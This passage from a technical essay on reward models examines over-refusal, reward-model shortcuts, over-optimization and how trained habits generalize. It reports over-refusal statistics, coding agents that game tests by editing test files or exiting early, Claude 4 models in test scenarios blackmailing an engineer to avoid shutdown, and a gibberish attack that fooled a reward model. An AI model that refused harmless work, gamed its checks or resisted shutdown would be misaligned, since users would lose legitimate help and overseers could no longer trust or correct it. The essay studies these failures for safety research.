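| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

These rates are far below the 27% that Touvron and colleagues measured on borderline prompts, though the prompts differ and Anthropic's may be easier. The system prompt made every model refuse more harmless requests and respond safely to more harmful ones. The reward model and the training were the same with and without the system prompt, so neither can explain such differences.

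Requests about computer security are harder. In a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Opus 5 helped with 99.7% of acceptable but sensitive tasks and refused 83.6% of malicious ones. Sonnet 5 helped with 96.9% and refused 90.7%. Mythos 5 refused the same share of malicious tasks as Sonnet 5 but helped with 99.0% of the acceptable ones, so a simple trade-off between the two errors doesn't explain the results. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 was much better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at refusing malicious requests on such tasks, but over-refused more.

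All these tests left out the separate classifiers that screen requests to the public Fable models. When one fires, the system passes the request to an older, less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. The user often still gets an answer, so a fallback is milder than a refusal, and a tester has to decide how to count it.

Independent tests of Fable 5 included the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, as saying that the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Another researcher found that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

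Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, because its tests had shown that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks to an older model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the older model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task in the weeks before the change.

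The arrangement continued in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Approved organizations can apply for Mythos. If Fable blocks a harmless question that Mythos answers, that is therefore evidence about the safeguards, not the model's training.

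### Other causes of over-refusal

Classifiers outside the model explain many of the false alarms of 2026, but not refusals by open models that people run without a filter.

Those refusals could come from example answers. The experiments on refusal triggers and contrastive refinement show that training on about a thousand refusals can make a model turn down many harmless requests, with no reward model involved. The mechanism is similar to the one in the argument, because the model learns to refuse when it sees a cue that accompanies refusals in the data. But the fault would be in the language model from the start, so replacing the reward model would not remove its cause.

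A developer may also accept false alarms on purpose. Suppose a false refusal costs F and helping with a harmful request costs H. If the probability that a request is harmful is *p*, refusing has the lower expected cost whenever

p > F / (F + H).

If H is 999 times F, the threshold is 0.1%, so the best policy refuses a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Anthropic applies this logic in its account of its biology safeguards, which describes a safety margin of requests that are blocked even though they are very likely harmless. Such a margin poorly explains the refusals of 2023. Hardly anyone who asks how to kill a Python process means harm, and the correct answer wouldn't help a violent person hurt anyone. Even a very cautious developer would want a system that recognizes this.

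The 85% reduction in fallbacks could reflect a higher threshold for flagging requests, better recognition of harmless ones, or both. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful requests through, which better recognition can avoid. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use content. Comparing the old and new classifiers at thresholds where they miss the same share of harmful requests would separate the two effects.

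Labelling rules are another possible cause. If a developer told labellers to prefer a refusal whenever a request mentioned weapons, then relaxed the policy without relabelling the data, a reward model could predict those labels perfectly and still favour too many refusals by the new standard. Inconsistent instructions would have a similar effect on average. Lambert names data guidelines among the causes of the 2023 refusals. OpenAI researchers gave the cost of updating such labels as one reason for developing rule-based rewards, which a later section describes.

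These explanations make different predictions, and a developer with access to its own data and models could test them.

| Cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Shortcut in the reward model | Labels on similar pairs favour the correct command or do not exist, but the reward model scores the refusal higher |
| Example answers | The language model already refuses before reinforcement learning, while the reward model scores the command higher |
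| Old or inconsistent labels | Labels on similar pairs favour the refusal |
| Deliberate margin | Refusals increase with the probability and severity of harm, not with alarming words as such |
| Outside classifier | The refusal disappears when the classifier is off |

Over-refusal can have more than one cause at once. If example answers taught a language model to refuse harmless prompts, a faulty reward model could then prevent reinforcement learning from correcting it. Training the reward model without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and keeping everything else fixed, would show how much the reward model contributes.

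Published studies of over-refusal mostly examine finished chatbots or models fine-tuned on example answers, so they do not include this test. They give good evidence that thin coverage of harmless look-alikes causes over-refusal in language models. It is reasonable to infer that reward models learn the same rule from the same kind of gap, given the toxicity classifier and the low scores that reward models give to some identity words. But the refusals of 2023 do not strongly support this inference, and most of the false alarms around Fable 5 do not support it at all.

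### Harm in mild words

A rule that relies on alarming words also wrongly passes harmful requests that contain none. Lu and colleagues give "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" as an example of a harmful prompt, though every word in it could appear in a personnel manual. Their harmless counterpart, which asks how to eliminate jobs at a company, has an equally ominous verb.

Both errors can come from the same pattern in the data. If most harmful requests in a dataset contain an alarming word and most harmless ones do not, the word predicts the label well, and the data contain few harmless requests with the word and few harmful requests without it. Adding harmless requests with alarming words fills only the first gap. Anthropic warns that sophisticated users with harmful aims make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so the mildly worded harmful requests may include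 some of the most serious.

Over-refusal can fall because a model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because its developer made it more willing to answer everything, in which case more harmful requests also succeed. In the trigger experiments, some of the improvement came with more harmful requests succeeding. After the contrastive stage, the models answered many more harmless requests while their responses to harmful ones remained about as safe, which is closer to a real improvement in telling the two apart.

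## What optimization does with a shortcut

The argument's fifth premise is that optimizing against a reward model produces behaviour that the model wrongly rewards. This can happen even if the reward model ranks nearly all held-out pairs correctly. Held-out pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs, so they have the same gaps in coverage. They also contain typical responses, whereas optimization selects for the highest-scoring ones, which may be those the reward model overrates.

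Suppose a reward model wrongly scores one kind of response above all others, and one in 1,000 of a language model's responses is of that kind. About 0.2% of held-out pairs include such a response, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-N selection returns one of these responses whenever the candidates include one, which happens for 1.6% of prompts with 16 candidates and for 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because it trains the language model to produce such responses more often.

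In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. Regret measures how far a policy (a trained system's way of acting or answering) falls short of the best one. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest behaviour in the data. For any fixed error, a bad policy can score highest under some reward model within that error if the policy's behaviour is rare enough in the data. They call this an error-regret mismatch. Similar problems remain with penalties such as the KL penalty.

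Fluri's blog post about the paper, also called *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, gives the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data would look like this, so a reward model could score such answers highly with almost no increase in its average error. The proof shows that such a reward model exists, but not that training would produce it. Simplicity bias makes some errors more likely than others, including those that come from extending a shortcut to contexts the training data doesn't cover.

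### A best-of-N example

Suppose a reward model computes

score = quality + b × length,

where quality and length are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length carries no information about quality, and *b* is the strength of the shortcut. Let m be the expected highest value among N draws from that distribution. The response that best-of-N selects then has

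expected quality = m / √(1 + b²) and expected length = b × m / √(1 + b²).

With 16 candidates, m is 1.77. The table converts length into words by assuming an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 50.

| b | Pairs ranked correctly by quality | Expected quality | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 200 words |
| 0.25 | 92% | 1.71 | 221 words |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.58 | 239 words |
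| 1 | 75% | 1.25 | 262 words |
| 2 | 65% | 0.79 | 279 words |

At b = 0.5, the shortcut prevents only about a tenth of the possible gain in quality, but it makes the selected responses 20% longer. Quality still rises with the number of candidates, because the extra length does no harm here.

Now suppose that one prompt in 20 asks for a single sentence, and that the value of a response to such a prompt is quality − 4 × length. The reward model still uses b = 0.5. On these prompts, the selected response has an expected value of −1.58, compared with 0 for a response picked at random. Any amount of selection does worse than picking at random: the expected value is −0.50 with two candidates and −2.90 with 1,000.

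This would barely show up in ordinary measurements. Accuracy on held-out pairs would be 83% instead of 85%, and the average value over all prompts would keep rising with the number of candidates, because the other 19 out of 20 prompts improve.

### Accurate rewards and failed robots

Simulated robots provide a more extreme example. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of movements. They trained a reward model on the labeled pairs, then compared a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward.

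| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Learned reward's score for the policy trained on it | Learned reward's score for the policy trained on the true reward | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

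The learned reward scored the worse policy higher in every task, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the error was in the learned reward. Annotator bias cannot explain the error, because the labels came from the true reward.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. Both measures improve as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps improving after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot earned extra reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head. The preferred direction of movement reverses once the spoon passes the mouth, but the training data barely covered this reversal.

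In the reaching task, speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data. The robot arm folded up and spun much faster than it ever had in that data. The reward model correctly scored an ordinary folded arm below a successful reach.

Better test accuracy did not reliably lead to better behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models trained on less data that reached only 98.5%. But these reward models were small networks trained from scratch, and a pretrained language model might avoid some of their mistakes.

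In language models, accuracy and behaviour are also only loosely linked, but the results are much less dramatic. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on its benchmark with the quality of the language models trained with them. Poor reward models led to worse language models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good ones. Quality dropped significantly when the prompts used for reinforcement learning came from a different source than the reward model's training prompts. It also dropped when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, so unfamiliar prompts are not the only cause of these drops.

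### How much of the improvement was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how a preference for longer answers affected reinforcement learning. They used three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to general questions; Stack, which ranks technical answers by votes; and RLCD, which contains artificially generated conversations. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a 7-billion-parameter language model.

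To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted responses into groups spanning 20 tokens and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. A gain within a group cannot come from much longer answers. They also trained language models with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
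| Average length before training, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the initial model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the initial model, length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the preference for length grew at each stage. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched only 55.7% of the labels. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, which corresponds to a *b* of about 1 in the best-of-N example. Nearly all the gain in reward from optimization then came from writing more.

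The length formula worked about as well as the learned rewards, but training on it did more than lengthen answers. The longest of eight responses from the initial WebGPT model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these responses were longer on average than those from the model trained on the formula. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the language model had to fill the space with more descriptive text. AI judges decided all these comparisons and may have favoured length themselves.

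Tripling the weight of the KL penalty kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens and reduced the gain in reward, but length still explained about 85% of that gain. The penalty limited how far the language model moved, but it did not change which features the reward model favoured.

### When more optimization makes answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of them. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

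The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial language model, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to each reward model and method. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the whole gain from optimization is lost. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. In this setup, a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold scores as stopping early.

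Independent noise cannot explain the fall if quality and noise are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that gold scores would then keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy predicts, as in the first version of the best-of-N example. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They give the example of a reward model that learns "longer is better" from data in which this is true, then applies it to answers that are already too long. In other experiments, they had seen very long answers to requests that called for short ones, but they did not test how much of the fall came from length.

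*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. It fitted the formula used for reinforcement learning to win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length was not the only cause. Smaller models, and models with a tighter KL limit, relied more on length.

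Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If *p* is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data-dependent limit by only 37%. They recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), since a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks over-optimization.

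A test of the prediction used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, although for the smallest proxy this was not clearly distinguishable from growth with log M itself.

The theory assumes that a response's quality does not change with the prompt, so it does not cover prompts that reverse a preference. A KL limit that works well on average could still be too loose for those prompts. For the one-sentence requests in the best-of-N example, the right limit is zero.

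### Gibberish with high scores

The responses that a reward model scores highest may not be language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. They had a language model write an answer, replaced every token with another using a fixed random table, and gave the scrambled text to the reward model. They then used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to train the language model to write answers that scored highly after scrambling.

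Before training, the scrambled answers scored an average of −18.2. After training, they averaged 43.8 on 100 new prompts, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. All 800 scrambled answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response consisted of repeated strings such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages.

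Random tokens scored only −3.4 on average, so optimization had found particular patterns that the reward model overrated, not a general preference for gibberish. A second scrambling method also worked, and both methods worked against a reward model built on Qwen.

This is mainly a gap in response coverage, since preference datasets seldom compare a good answer with pages of scrambled code. The attack worked on many prompts, which suggests the weakness is largely context-free, but the language model could tailor its gibberish to each prompt. Scoring the same gibberish under different prompts would directly test whether the weakness depends on context.

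Ordinary training is also much less likely to find such text, because a language model that starts out fluent almost never writes it and a KL penalty discourages large moves away from fluent writing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with reward models from this family produced better language models than training with a baseline reward model. A reward model can therefore be useful for limited optimization and still fail badly under unlimited search.

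### One trick for every prompt

A context-free shortcut is unusually easy for optimization to find because the same change to a response raises the score on every prompt. In a batch of 64 prompts, it can earn extra reward 64 times, while a shortcut that works on one prompt in 1,000 has a chance to earn it about once every 16 batches. The language model also doesn't need to learn when to use a context-free shortcut.

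Optimizing for a context-free shortcut should produce the same habit in every context. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths of answers before and after training hardly overlapped, so the language models were not adding detail only where a question needed it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that after too much optimization, summaries of unrelated Reddit posts followed one ungrammatical template, which included the phrase "stubbornly postponees".

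The same work tested a possible source of such habits by adding "What should I do?", a question that suits posts asking for advice, to good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the summary with the question in about 66% of cases, and one with 6.7 billion preferred it in about 26%.

AI judges can have similar weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that adding a short phrase such as "Solution", or even a single colon, could make a judge give a high score regardless of the answer's quality.

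Refusal can be such a trick too. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained language models on separate rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness, with adjustable weights. When harmlessness had most of the weight, models trained on HH-RLHF prompts refused even to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but another harmlessness reward model, held out of training, penalized them.

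This case is closer to the "kill" example than most studies of over-refusal, because the reward model itself scored the wrong response higher. Thin coverage is a plausible cause, since the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF come mainly from attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they found that the problem disappeared on BeaverTails, a dataset of genuinely harmful prompts, where refusing is correct. An evaluation that used only such prompts would not have revealed the problem.

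Developers can easily notice a uniform habit by tracking average length, the refusal rate and repeated phrases during training, and comparing them across kinds of request. But the habit alone does not prove that the reward model has a context-free shortcut, because a language model can also learn a behavior that earned reward on only some prompts and apply it to others.

### Hacks of checkable tasks

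Many cases of reward hacking are not caused by thin preference data. For example, a coding agent that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it might edit the test file. These tricks depend on the test inputs and on which files the agent can change, so a trick that works in one environment may fail in another.

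These hacks come from incomplete tests and graders that the agent can tamper with. In these cases, no reward model has inferred a rule from labelled pairs, so collecting preferences in more contexts would not help. The developer has to write better tests or protect the grader. Some of these hacks work on many tasks, for instance when hundreds of tasks share test software that counts an early exit as a pass. The agent may then exit early on every task, which looks like the habit a context-free shortcut produces, but the fault is in the test software.

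## When a lesson spreads to new contexts and when it stays put

The argument's fourth premise is that a reward model applies a rule learned in a few contexts to the rest, so one trained on violent uses of "kill" would also mark down a correct answer about Python that used the word. The policy, meaning the language model in training, generalizes too. It can carry a habit that earned reward in one context into contexts where no reward applied, or fail to extend good behaviour that the reward model scored correctly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a policy can perform badly after deployment even if every reward in training was right.

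Most of the evidence on how lessons spread concerns policies rather than reward models, so it tests the premise only indirectly. DPO is the exception, because the same weights serve as both policy and reward model.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt asked for playful language. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. A later analysis found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it.

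OpenAI then compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. So within the Nerdy condition, the preference held across most kinds of task, much as a context-free shortcut would. OpenAI does not say whether a learned reward model or some other grader produced the scores.

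The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the policy spread the habit of using creature words to other contexts. As these words became more common in training samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. They could still be much rarer without the prompt. For example, a word that goes from one in 100 answers to one in 10 with the prompt, and from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 without it, becomes ten times as common in both cases.

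The habit could also spread by a second route. Developers reuse model outputs as example answers in later training, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. If those examples lack the Nerdy prompt, a model trained on them learns the habit directly in ordinary contexts, without having to generalize from the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of the two routes.

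In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding agent.

### Safety training that stayed in chat

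Anthropic had the opposite problem with its Claude 4 models, whose good behaviour in chat did not carry over to agentic tasks. In fictional test scenarios where the models could act by themselves through tools, they sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the training environments for harmlessness at the time were conversations without tools.

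The researchers concluded that the misbehaviour came mainly from a gap in the safety training, rather than from training that had accidentally encouraged it. The model filled the gap with expectations from pretraining, including some from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

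An earlier Anthropic experiment (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) produced a similar split. The researchers took models that had learned to exploit their rewards in production-like reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned, and gave them RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026), misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones.

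*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same kind of gap outside Anthropic. Prompts that models refused in text-only chat led to violations in up to 85% of cases once the models had tools. The refusals show that the models had learned to decline these requests in chat. The 0% violation rate in chat means little, since a model without tools can hardly commit an operational violation.

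Because their training covered few agentic tasks, these models were too permissive with tools. If a rule learned in training always spread to contexts the training didn't cover, they would have been as cautious with tools as they were in chat, or too cautious.

Yet training on chat data can also change behaviour on agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour on the agentic tests to about 1%, roughly the same rate as 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble those tests. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. Both versions covered the same kind of context, so coverage alone did not determine how far the lesson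 spread.

### Marks, counterexamples and prior habits

A calculation with invented numbers shows what could decide between the two outcomes. Suppose training rewards a habit only in contexts with a recognizable mark, such as a particular system prompt, and raises the habit's log-odds there by 4. (If a habit has probability *p*, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)).) A shared weight *a* acts in every context, and a second weight *m* acts only through the mark, which has strength *s*. The rewards require

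a + s × m = 4.

Every split between the two weights gives the same reward. If training leads to the smallest weights, as in the earlier example about "kill", then a = 4/(1 + s²). The table shows how common the habit becomes in contexts without the mark.

| Training contexts | Habit had a rate of 4.7% elsewhere | Habit had a rate of 0.25% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No mark (s = 0) | 73% | 12% |
| Moderate mark (s = 1) | 27% | 1.8% |
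| Strong mark (s = 3) | 7% | 0.4% |
| Any mark, plus training that holds the old rate elsewhere | 4.7% | 0.25% |

The shared weight multiplies the odds of the habit by the same factor in every context. The nearly equal proportional rise in goblins is therefore close to the first row, as if the Nerdy prompt had hardly distinguished its context from others.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested what makes a mark effective. They fine-tuned two small language models on four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins, under each of 15 system prompts. For each of the 120 resulting models, they computed

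narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

They also measured how far each training prompt shifted the original model's internal representations from their position without a system prompt. Prompts that caused larger shifts tended to confine the behaviour more, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

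Earlier training can make a distinctive prompt less effective at confining a lesson to its context. When the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under other prompts, the narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where the Nerdy prompt seems distinctive enough that it should have confined the habit better than it did.

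The absence of tools may have been a distinguishing feature of Anthropic's safety data. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat environments. The tools were never useful for the task, but agentic behaviour improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

Training examples of the opposite behaviour in other contexts also keep a lesson from spreading. Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, misbehaves on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. Less than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt told it to format its answers to the same questions as Python strings. The small share of good examples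 hid most of the problem unless the prompt contained a cue that a standard test would not include.

Developers can limit how far a lesson spreads by adding examples that contrast with it. Tülu 3's training data contained about 250 examples that rejected false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. *Chunky Post-Training* reduced this error by adding examples that accepted true claims in the same format.

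Zhao and colleagues kept a lesson to one context without writing counterexamples. While training Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under one prompt, they penalized any change in how it behaved when it had no system prompt. The penalty reduced the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high. In reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that the model could fool, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of responses after ordinary training, even under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% of responses under every prompt, including the training prompt. They suggest that the penalty kept the model from finding the trick often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

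A lesson that spreads weakly may not overcome a model's prior habits. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests without a system prompt, and it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse lowered acceptance to 26.2%. The original model accepted none under that prompt, and only 76.1% under a prompt telling it to accept. Both models partly kept their usual behaviour despite explicit instructions.

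### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting deliberately ties a behaviour to an instruction in the prompt. Anthropic describes the method as changing the training prompts to request an undesired behaviour, then using the model with ordinary prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

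Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models the effect by assuming that a roughly constant fraction *k* of what a model learns under one prompt carries over to a neutral one. Suppose a model gives brief answers 10% of the time under a neutral prompt and 85% of the time when asked for them, and training favours a rate of 90%. Training with the neutral prompt would raise the rate by 80 points. Training with the request leaves only 5 points to learn, so the rate under the neutral prompt would rise by 5*k* points. On this account, a good inoculation prompt already produces the behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that prompts which elicit a trait more strongly inoculate better.

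A simpler explanation is that the training prompt differs from the test prompts. Any fixed sentence that appears only in training could mark the training context, whatever the sentence means. Tan and colleagues tested this with insecure code. A prompt that described the model as malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but a similar-looking prompt that said only that the model writes code did not, and neither did a meaningless string. Changing the prompt was therefore not enough to produce the effect on that dataset, although it could contribute more on others.

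Experiments from 2026 suggest that inoculation prompting leaves much of the unwanted behaviour in the model. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Adolf Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in a certain format. They added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten models then claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many cases. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording revived the persona.

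Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment were the strongest triggers when reused, as one would expect if the model had learned to make the behaviour depend on the prompt. The prompts that trigger the behaviour need not share the original prompt's meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked risky training data with an invented token, and prompts that negated the marked context often still produced misaligned answers. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), similarity between the model's internal states is a better predictor of which prompts will revive a behaviour than similarity between the texts.

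The leakage depends partly on which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they restored the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning had no such effect.

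Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. *Steering RL Training* found that it gave Qwen3-4B only modest and highly variable protection against reward hacking itself. In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues, the cheating rate under a prompt that forbade cheating fell only from 53.6% to 39.1%. These figures measure different things, since a model can keep cheating on code without becoming deceptive elsewhere.

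The changed prompt therefore explains some of the effect, but how much seems to vary with the dataset, the prompt and the training method. Inoculation can leave a model with less to learn and also tie what it does learn to the training prompt.

### From policies back to reward models

This evidence does not directly show how a reward model extends a rule. In the goblin case, the preference for creature words held across many tasks, but the audit concerned the Nerdy reward and did not test whether the same grader would also have given higher scores to mentions of goblins in a condolence letter written under another personality.

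Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used a preference model, another name for a reward model, to select example answers for agentic dilemmas, a context that its training may have covered poorly. Training on its selections worked even less well than training on answers chosen by an AI judge, which had lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers think the preference model was poorly calibrated for this setting. They do not report which features raised its scores, so the failure could have come from a rule carried over from chat, from pretraining or from something less systematic.

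Training data that covers few contexts doesn't determine how a reward model will behave in other contexts, and the same is true for policies. A reward model could fit preference pairs about violence by penalizing "kill" everywhere, only where someone intends harm, or only where some incidental feature of those prompts appears. With the second or third rule, it could still rank answers about Python correctly by relying on preferences from other training data or on what its language model learned in pretraining. The reward model may learn to penalize "kill" regardless of context, but the gap in the data doesn't by itself make that the likely result.

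## Ways to make rewards depend on context

Different remedies for context-free rewards address different premises of the argument. Collecting judgments in more contexts addresses the first two, because a rule that ignores context then fits the data badly. Changing the training objective addresses the third, the tendency to settle on such a rule. A written standard reduces how much the reward model has to infer from labels. A KL penalty addresses only the fifth premise, because it doesn't change the reward itself.

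### Training on preference reversals

Suppose the training data contain the same two responses twice, with different prompts and opposite labels. A context-free reward has the same gap *g* both times, so its average loss is

½ × [−log sigmoid(g) − log sigmoid(−g)].

This loss is 0.69 at g = 0 and rises in both directions, reaching 1.13 at g = 2. Any context-free preference between the two responses increases the loss, so the reward model can get below 0.69 only by using the prompt.

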